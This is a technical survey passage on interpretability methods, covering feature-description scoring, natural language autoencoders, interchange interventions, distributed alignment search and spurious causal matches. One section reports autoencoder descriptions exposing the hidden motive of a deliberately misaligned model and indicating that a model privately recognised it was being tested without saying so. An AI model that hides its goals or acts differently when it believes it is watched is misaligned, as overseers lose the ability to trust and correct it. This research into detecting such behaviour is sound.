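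Steering with several features was far less additive. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variation unexplained, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the measured results. Adding terms for pairs of directions improved these figures to 39% and 0.779, but made the ranking worse in 4 of the 14 subjects. Each direction belonged to a different layer, so edits in earlier layers could alter the effects of later ones. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, whereas the other experiments used continuous scores, so the gap may not be due to steering alone. The size of the edit probably matters too, since halving the removed contributions in the earlier experiments made the effects more nearly additive in eight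 of nine cases.

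## Checking the verbal descriptions of features

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction and an activation strength, but it doesn't label the feature. People or language models write labels such as "Texas" after looking at when a feature is active or what it does, and readers of an explanation usually see only the label. Because a dictionary can have millions of features, researchers often use one language model to write the labels and another to check them.

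### From activating passages to a description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the procedure has three steps.

1. Run the model over a large body of text, in this case ten million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask what they have in common.
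3. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, together with new passages, and measure how well it predicts the feature's activity on them.

The prediction can take several forms. In simulation, the scorer estimates the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. In detection, the scorer only identifies which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some passages have the wrong tokens marked, and the scorer identifies which markings are correct.

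### Precision and recall

Detection treats a description as a classifier. Its precision is the share of passages matching the description on which the feature is active. Its recall is the share of all activating passages that match the description. Suppose 50 passages match a description and the feature is active on 40 of them, but it is active on 200 passages in total. Precision is 40/50, or 80%. Recall is 40/200, or 20%, because the description misses the other 160 activating passages.

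EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision, while "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

Precision also depends on the mix of test passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 other passages per feature, although a typical feature is active on fewer than one passage in 10,000. A description that accepts 80% of the activating passages and 5% of the others has a precision of 80/85, or 94%, in this balanced test. In a million ordinary passages, 100 of them activating, it would accept 80 correctly and 49,995 wrongly, for a precision of 0.16%. Descriptions used to search ordinary text therefore need a much stricter test. EleutherAI suggests using passages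 that activate similar features as the negative examples, because random passages are too easy to reject.

### Weak activations

An explainer often writes a feature's description from only the passages where the feature is strongest. If the "stop" feature reaches a strength of 10 after "don't" but only 3 after "won't", the 40 strongest passages may all contain "don't", which leaves the explainer with no evidence that the feature also responds to "won't". Across more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest passages were better at rejecting non-activating text but missed more of the activating text, especially where the feature was weak. A scorer that is also given only the strongest passages will not detect these misses.

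Sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths raises recall but sometimes produces a description too vague to be useful. The vagueness may come from the feature itself, since EleutherAI notes that weak activations tend to have less to do with the feature's main concept. Recall is easier to interpret when researchers report it separately for strong and weak activations.

### How much the scores depend on the test

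In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the researchers scored about 250 features per experiment repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated how much of the variance in the scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that a single score says almost nothing about which features have the better descriptions. (Estimates can fall slightly below 0.) These are the values for a model called Apertus-8B:

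| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly affected its simulation or detection score, but drawing new passages changed the ranking of features almost completely. For both scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. This may be partly because the features differ little in quality, which lowers the overlap even when the scores are not especially noisy. Either way, anyone who picks features by their scores should average over several draws.

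Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings on 81 descriptions, and fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But fuzzing is sensitive to wording, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

The type of autoencoder explained little of the variation. For simulation scores on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, it accounted for less than 7% of the variance, while the sample of passages accounted for 59%. A small difference in scores between two autoencoders in separate papers may therefore come from differences in how they were tested.

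### Descriptions based on effects

Even a perfect detection score shows only that a description predicts when a feature is active, not that it describes how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly in passages about business and competition. The label "business competition" would predict its activity well, but amplifying the feature promoted words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who relied on that label to steer the model would get an unexpected result.

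Other features have no clear pattern of inputs. EleutherAI describes one that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could not explain this feature until it was given a list of the tokens that the feature promotes, which were "her", "she" and similar pronouns.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to describe effects. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction v, after rescaling, by the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token:

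token scores = W · rescale(v)

The highest scores show which tokens the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. This takes one matrix multiplication but works less well in early layers, whose features affect the output through later layers. The other method, token change, amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases an explainer turns the list of tokens into a description.

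They compared these methods with descriptions based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge saw text that the model being explained had written with this feature amplified, and text it had written with each of two random features amplified. The judge had to pick the text that fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

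For features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, descriptions from activating passages passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. The order reversed on the input test. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from activating passages passed that test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for vocabulary projection and 74% for token change. Giving the explainer both input and output evidence generally did best, and on Gemma it raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57% to 67%.

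These output results are modest, given the one-third baseline. The test also amplifies features well beyond their usual strengths, so it may not reflect what they do in ordinary use. This favours the token change method, which amplifies features too.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of descriptions for 100 features, all of which had passed both tests. The input-based and effect-based descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the two complemented each other or the effect-based one was more general. Since all the descriptions had passed, the differences are unlikely to be mere mistakes, and a label that covers only a feature's inputs or only its effects is incomplete. Paulo and colleagues likewise found a slight negative correlation between how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity and how well they described its effects.

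Effect-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate features that are never active in the available text. Prompts built from such descriptions and their tokens activated 62% of these features in the residual stream and 9% in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and a single token, so this shows that the features can be active but doesn't show that they matter in normal text.

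### Interpretability scores and steering

If good descriptions went with predictable effects, the autoencoders with the best-described features should also be the best for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this with 90 autoencoders for three language models. Its interpretability score, a form of detection, is the share of new passages on which a scorer correctly predicts whether the feature is active. For the steering score, a judge reads text written with the feature amplified and gives it 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

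Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.298 between autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores. This means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger (0.54) among the sparsest autoencoders, with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared among those with 520 or more.

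Many features hardly affect the output, which could have hidden a stronger relation. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved (on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2), but the correlation fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero. They add that the correlation can turn negative, though none of the negative values after selection was significant.

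The steering score for each autoencoder comes from whichever group of selected features steered best. This selection raises the scores and makes them depend partly on chance, so it may also have weakened the correlation. The comparison also uses averages over whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether an individual feature with a good description is easier to steer with. It does show that an interpretability score can't replace a steering test, which is unsurprising for a score based only on inputs.

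### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation vector at once, without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build them from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets about it. The second, the reconstructor, stops at the layer h came from. It receives only those snippets and produces a vector ĥ.

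1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many texts, with instructions to imagine what a model reading them would be thinking about. Both copies practise on these summaries and the matching activations.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those with a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². A penalty keeps its style close to that of the summaries.
3. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to bring ĥ closer to h.

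The descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first step and 60% to 80% by the end. The reconstruction error does not measure whether the text is readable, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions drifted into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several successes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs, which made it switch to a mouse rhyme about half the time. The edit could have just made the word "mouse" more likely, but another edit is harder to explain that way. The model had to give an odd number while its instructions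 offered a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led it to give odd numbers more often, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear through the public interface.

The descriptions also helped an auditing agent discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help with this. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that the model knew it was being tested. In seven of those 10, the model never said so.

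But the descriptions also make false claims about the text the model has read, and training did not make these claims rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens and confirming them with other methods.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld objected in October 2026 that a description can earn the reward just by identifying the activation, and their objection applies directly to this training. A false claim about what the activation does is not penalized if it doesn't change ĥ, and may even increase the reward if its wording happens to move ĥ closer to h.

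Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This looks like evidence that truer descriptions produce better reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the effect depends on closeness of topic rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

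They accept that the steering experiments reveal states that affect the output, but they do not accept that such a state is a "belief" about rewards. Likewise, a state that responds to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern as awareness of being tested. They propose editing the disputed clause and running both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction ĥ does not change, the reconstruction score does not support the clause. If it does change, one can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

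The argument is right about what the score measures, but it leaves open how often the descriptions explain behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), three of whom had helped develop the method, measured this by editing prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to natural language autoencoders, or to sparse autoencoder features with written descriptions, than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

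Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can even lose useful content as reconstruction improves. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. The descriptions became better at revealing a book's historical period and the technique behind a mathematical answer early in training, then got worse while reconstruction kept improving. Even so, with almost every wording of the question, Qwen could identify a book's period, or a writer's age group or native language, more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself.

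Some of the false claims were also avoidable. Rewarding true statements about the text only in the last 50 rounds of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

One of their tests was to determine whether a misleading mark beside a wrong option had caused Qwen to choose a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds, and no change to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even an accurate description of an activation would not reveal whether the mark caused the error.

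## Checking that a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Some explanations go beyond individual features and describe a whole algorithm. For example, a researcher might propose that a language model adds two numbers by carrying the one. To test such a claim, researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the network's answer still agrees with the algorithm's.

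### Swapping the carry

The first step is to write the algorithm as a graph in which each variable depends on earlier ones. For two-digit addition, the inputs are the tens digits x₁₀ and y₁₀ and the ones digits x₁ and y₁:

carry = 1 if x₁ + y₁ is more than 9, and 0 otherwise

ones = last digit of x₁ + y₁

tens = x₁₀ + y₁₀ + carry

For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the last digit is 1 and the carry is 1. The tens digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 91. A network that had memorised every sum would also answer 91, so correct answers to ordinary sums can't show whether a network uses a carry.

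Sutter and colleagues illustrate the test with 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, as the source.

1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the carry its value from the source, which is 0. The tens fall to 8. The last digit stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on the carry, so the answer is 81.
2. Run the network on the source and record the part of its activations that supposedly holds the carry.
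3. Run the network on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded value, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Check whether the network answers 81.

Since 81 is the wrong sum, a network that adds well is unlikely to produce it for any other reason. If the network still answers 91, either that part doesn't hold the carry or the later layers don't use it. If it answers 29, the part probably holds the whole answer.

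### The definition and the score

Causal abstraction requires the two outputs to match for every base b and source s.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a stricter definition. It uses a map τ that translates states of the network N into values of the variables of the algorithm A. For every input x and every intervention i on the network,

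τ( N(x; i) ) = A( τ(x); τ(i) )

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. This condition covers all the variables at once, as well as values that no source input would produce.

Networks trained on complicated tasks rarely meet such a condition exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

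IIA = (pairs of b and s with matching outputs) / (pairs tried)

Researchers usually test only pairs of inputs that the network answers correctly without intervention. This keeps the network's own mistakes from counting against the explanation, but the score then doesn't reflect how the network arrives at wrong answers.

### Learning where the variable is

A test on individual neurons can reject an algorithm that the network does carry out. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that checks whether its two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

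h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores a copy of each input and then checks both copies. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping the copy of p should change the answer to "true". But swapping h₁ only raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, which brings the sum to 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

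Rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal p and q. Swapping the first of these and then undoing the rotation changes the hidden activations to (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The proposed algorithm was correct, but its variables lie along the rotated directions rather than in individual neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such a rotation by training.

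1. Choose a layer, a token and the number of coordinates k that the variable may occupy. Start with a random rotation R.
2. For many pairs of base and source, use the algorithm to compute the answer after the swap, such as 81.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both activation vectors with R. Copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the remaining layers run. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer.
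5. Adjust R to lower the loss while keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat from step 3.
6. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

If k is 1, step 3 comes down to

h_new = h_b + ( v · (h_s − h_b) ) v

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, and v is the learned direction, with length 1. In the tiny network v is (0.94, 0.34), and the formula turns (−0.34, 0.94) into (0.60, 1.28), as before.

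The analyst still has to choose k and where to look. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the rotation. *PLOT* (2026) narrows down where to look with a method that uses less compute, before training any rotation. In a small recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers, PLOT first picked one time step for each carry. DAS then found the same directions at those steps as in a search over every step.

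Step 2 uses the algorithm only to produce answers, so *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaces it with a list of possible answers and a rule for the swap. Suppose a multiple-choice question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the model chooses the second. In the source question, which has other labels, it chooses the fourth. If a subspace holds the position of the chosen option, swapping in its value from the source question should make the model answer "A" to the first question. The target comes from the model's own probabilities on the source question, so the method doesn't need the correct answers. It did about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, a subspace trained this way tracked the model's answers, including the wrong ones, better than one trained on the correct answers.

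### Wider classes of alignment map

A rotation is the most restrictive alignment map in common use. The next step up is any invertible linear map, for which the swap of one coordinate becomes

h_new = h_b + ( r · (h_s − h_b) ) w

Here r is the direction that reads the variable's value and w is the direction that writes it. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, whereas a linear map only requires r · w = 1. This freedom can help if a network stores a variable in a skewed way, but it also lets the map read one property and write to an unrelated one. Sutter and colleagues obtained a spurious match for the carry in this way.

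*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines DAS for any invertible map, including non-linear ones. Non-linear maps can be useful because some networks seem to store information non-linearly. But with no limit on the map, the test becomes uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports an IIA above 80% for non-linear maps on networks with random weights. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the class of map is stated with it.

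### Causal scrubbing

DAS tests whether changing a variable changes the output as predicted. In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which changes everything that should make no difference under the hypothesis and checks that the output stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothesis in this method as the network's graph of computations, a simpler graph that supposedly explains it, and a map from the simpler graph's nodes to parts of the network.

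Suppose we hypothesize that one part of a network passes on only the carry. The procedure below uses 27 + 64 as the base input.

1. Replace the value of that part with its value on a random sum that also has a carry, such as 38 + 45.
2. Replace every connection that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on an unrelated random sum.
3. Do the same for the inputs of each part, working backwards through the network, so that no connection keeps its original value unless chance restores it.
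4. Measure how much the loss rises over many base inputs.

If the loss hardly rises, the information named in the hypothesis is sufficient for the behaviour. A large rise means the hypothesis omits or misdescribes something the behaviour depends on.

Scrubbing is more lenient towards hypotheses that claim too much. If a hypothesis claims that a useless part passes on both numbers in full, the part's replacement value can come only from an input with the same two numbers, so nothing changes and the claim passes the test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* accordingly ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three such tests and full causal abstraction as the strictest. Locally consistent abstractions, which compare the network and the explanation only one step after each intervention, fall in between.

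The other limitation is the amount of computation required. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that each path through the graph needs its own part of a run, and the number of paths grows exponentially. With two routes at each of ten layers, there are 1,024 paths. This makes the full method impractical for moderately complicated hypotheses, and circuit discovery uses a simpler version that tests only whether a connection matters.

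### Which variables researchers have located

The clearest successes come from small networks. Geiger and colleagues trained one to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z). The natural algorithm first works out whether the objects in each pair are equal. DAS found both of these intermediate results in the first layer with an IIA of up to 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest of the computation for the end, scored at most 55%, where guessing gives 50%. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, but that can't explain such a large gap between the two algorithms. Comparing outputs could not have distinguished the algorithms, since both produce the right answer on every input.

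*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies the same test to language models. It compares DAS with methods that select neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and with swapping the whole activation vector. The variables include the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the letter that the model should output, facts about a city, and the carry. The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, at whichever layer worked best.

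| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple questions | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Position of right option, simple questions | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of right option, science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
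| Carry in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

The perfect scores for the answer letter are unimpressive, because at a late enough layer the whole vector already determines the answer, so copying all of it makes the model give the source's answer. The position is a better test because the two questions use different letters, so swapping the whole vector also copies the wrong letter.

In half of the city tests, the prompt is about the attribute being swapped. In the other half, it is about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 50%. Compared with that baseline, 83% for the continent is reasonable and 64% for the country is weak.

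DAS was the best method overall, as expected, since only it learns its directions from the algorithm's answers. More surprisingly, autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Both methods used the same training signal to choose from a fixed set, so the selection process did not put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. For these variables, at least, the dictionaries didn't contain better units than the network's neurons.

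The clearest failure in the benchmark was on the carry. Llama 3.1 8B gets 96% of the addition problems right, but the best score for the carry was 65%. The carry scores for Gemma 2 2B stayed at chance, perhaps because it processes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama processes a two-digit number as a single token. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly.

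Their choice of pairs also affects how to interpret this score. Half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those the base and the source have the same carry. In the other half of the pairs, the answer always has to change. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 25%, so 65% looks better than it would on a yes-or-no task. However, one of the example pairs has 17 + 75 = 92 as the base and 11 + 71 = 82 as the source. Removing the carry from 92 gives 82, which is also the source's sum, so that pair can't show whether the intervention transferred only the carry or the complete answer.

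A stricter test on another kind of addition gave a worse result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied boundless DAS to models that write out four-digit additions, using only pairs in which the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. The swap produced the right answer for one of 64 new pairs (1.6%) in a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, and for eight (12.5%) in the fully trained version. The search covered four layers and two positions, so it could have missed a carry stored elsewhere.

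### Later results on the benchmark

In a shared task that reused the benchmark, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Llama this raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, for its language from 70% to 79%, and for its continent from 83% to 89%. The best score for the position of the right option in simple questions rose from 91% to 94%. The best score for the carry stayed at 65%, although the team tried only the simpler of its two methods on it.

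Arad and colleagues warn that a map this flexible may learn the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. The simpler method did about as well as the more complex one, which is mildly reassuring because the simpler method has much less capacity to learn anything on its own.

Methods that find their units without using the algorithm have also improved. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by the region they fall in and the directions of variation within that region, instead of using one set of directions for the whole space. Its method did better than DAS on the continent variable, and on Llama it came within two points of DAS on the other variables tested. This weakens the benchmark's original finding that good results require supervision, though the method still selected units with a mask trained on the algorithm's answers.

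Small differences in measured effect between methods get more attention than they deserve. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, the network sets the range of possible effects for a swap along one direction, and the method's training objective determines where in that range the measured effect falls. A method can therefore get a larger effect because of its training objective, even if it hasn't found the variable more accurately.

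Comparing two algorithms with the same method avoids this problem. To decide whether 3 kilometres is more than 2,000 metres, a model could convert both quantities to a common scale, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and combine the results. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested both algorithms with DAS. Swapping the separate number and unit differences steered the models' decisions more strongly than swaps based on the common scale. The evidence favours the second algorithm, which is less tidy and which a researcher might not have thought to test.

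### What a score of 90% establishes

A score of 90% on new pairs means the swap made the network answer as the algorithm predicted nine times out of ten. If the predictions include answers like 81, which the network would otherwise rarely give, this score is good evidence that the chosen part can control the output in the way described. That evidence is enough for someone who wants to change the network's behaviour on similar inputs.

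How much more the score means depends on how often the answer should change. If it should change in half of the pairs, a score of 90% can mean that the result was right for every pair where the answer should stay the same and for 80% of the rest. If it should change in only a fifth, the score can be 90% even when half of the expected changes fail. It would help if papers reported separate scores for the two kinds of pair. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds that a score from a small sample needs a confidence interval.

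The failures may also follow a pattern. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a comparison of two symbols that is true half the time. At one place in the network, the variable for the final answer had an IIA of 78%. They then grouped inputs that could be swapped with each other successfully, which gave one group where "o₁ and o₂" was always false and another where it was always true. Swaps within a group nearly always worked, while swaps between groups often failed.

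The explanation is that this part of the network held only o₃, which is indistinguishable from the answer when "o₁ and o₂" is false. A calculation supports this. If the part holds only o₃, a swap always gives the predicted answer when the source's o₃ is true, which is half the time. When the source's o₃ is false, the swap gives the predicted answer only if "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in both inputs, which happens (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, of the time. The overall rate is therefore 81%, close to the measured 78%. So a variable with the wrong label can score around 80%, and a less evenly balanced set of inputs could bring it to 90%. Li and colleagues used the groups to improve the hypothesis, adding a variable for "o₁ and o₂" that DAS located almost perfectly at a later position.

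The IIA also depends on how large a space DAS searches. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the IIA comes from the search alone.

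A score of 100% does not establish what the network has computed by that layer. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 100%. But when they trained a second rotation inside that variable's subspace, the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The layer may have been storing the two words separately, before the network compared them. In the equality network, the same attempt to split the subspace failed, scoring 51%, so the first layer there had already replaced the objects with the relation between them.

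## Recognising a match that is spurious

An explanation can pass an interchange test even if the network never uses the variable it describes. Sometimes the alignment map does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. In other cases, the swapped activations affect the output through a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

### Any algorithm can match any network

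*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under five assumptions, that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task.

1. It is possible to list the inputs one after another, as it is for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
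4. The network has a neuron for every variable in the algorithm, in the right order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network gives the right output on every input.

These are fairly mild for a competent language model. The paper also proves that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keep different inputs apart.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. The inputs can be listed, so the activation vectors they produce can be listed too, whereas a single coordinate has more possible values than any list can hold. The map can therefore re-express the activations so that each coordinate by itself identifies the input. In the addition example, suppose the experimenter swaps the coordinate for the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. One coordinate then identifies 18 + 11 and the others identify 27 + 64. No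 ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation vector, including one from which the network outputs 81. The table has an entry like this for every pair of inputs. The carry is therefore worked out when the table is filled in, and the network only needs to be able to output 81.

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find by training, so the paper also reports experiments. The maps were small invertible neural networks, applied to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences about two people, like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that can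 do the task.

On the equality task with two pairs of objects, rotations located the two comparisons easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. More flexible maps located them almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the network makes the comparisons. The exception was an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Its interchange intervention accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small, since the layers do seem to contain that information.

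The maps for the sentences about two people worked on new sentences, but the IIA was low when the test used names absent from the training data, as would be expected of a lookup table.

### A minimal kind of implementation

The theorem resembles an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that simple theories of when a physical system carries out a computation make it trivial to claim that one does. Geiger and colleagues accept the new result but still count a match of this kind as a minimal form of implementation. For any change to a variable in the algorithm, the match supplies an operation on the network that gives the same result. The experimenter can also change one variable without disturbing the others.

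Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the equality task that computes whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never computes whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two values are equal, so one can recover that result by comparing them. With a suitable map, the algorithm that compares each pair and then combines the results is therefore an abstraction of this circuit. Many people would deny that the circuit really uses that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, not what counts as implementation.

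In their view, a good explanation helps predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge pairs of shapes and faces, and the explanation is that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. She should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If an explanation holds only under a map that is foreign to how the system works, there is little reason to expect it to hold for new inputs. They cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

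A minimal implementation may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network, but not for faithfulness, which concerns how the network produces its outputs when nobody is applying a map to it. The failure on new names supports the proposal to judge explanations by how well they generalise, but some false matches generalise well.

### Dormant directions

Restricting the map to rotations rules out lookup tables, but not every spurious match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

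h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone changes nothing. Now take 3 as the base and 5 as the source, and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The result is

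h_new = (3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 3)

The output is 2 + 3 = 5, exactly as if v carried the input. The swap uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which the network never does by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal, and heads in later layers read it. The researchers used DAS to look for the signal in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after that layer, both of which come after the heads that write it. The MLP turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on later computation.

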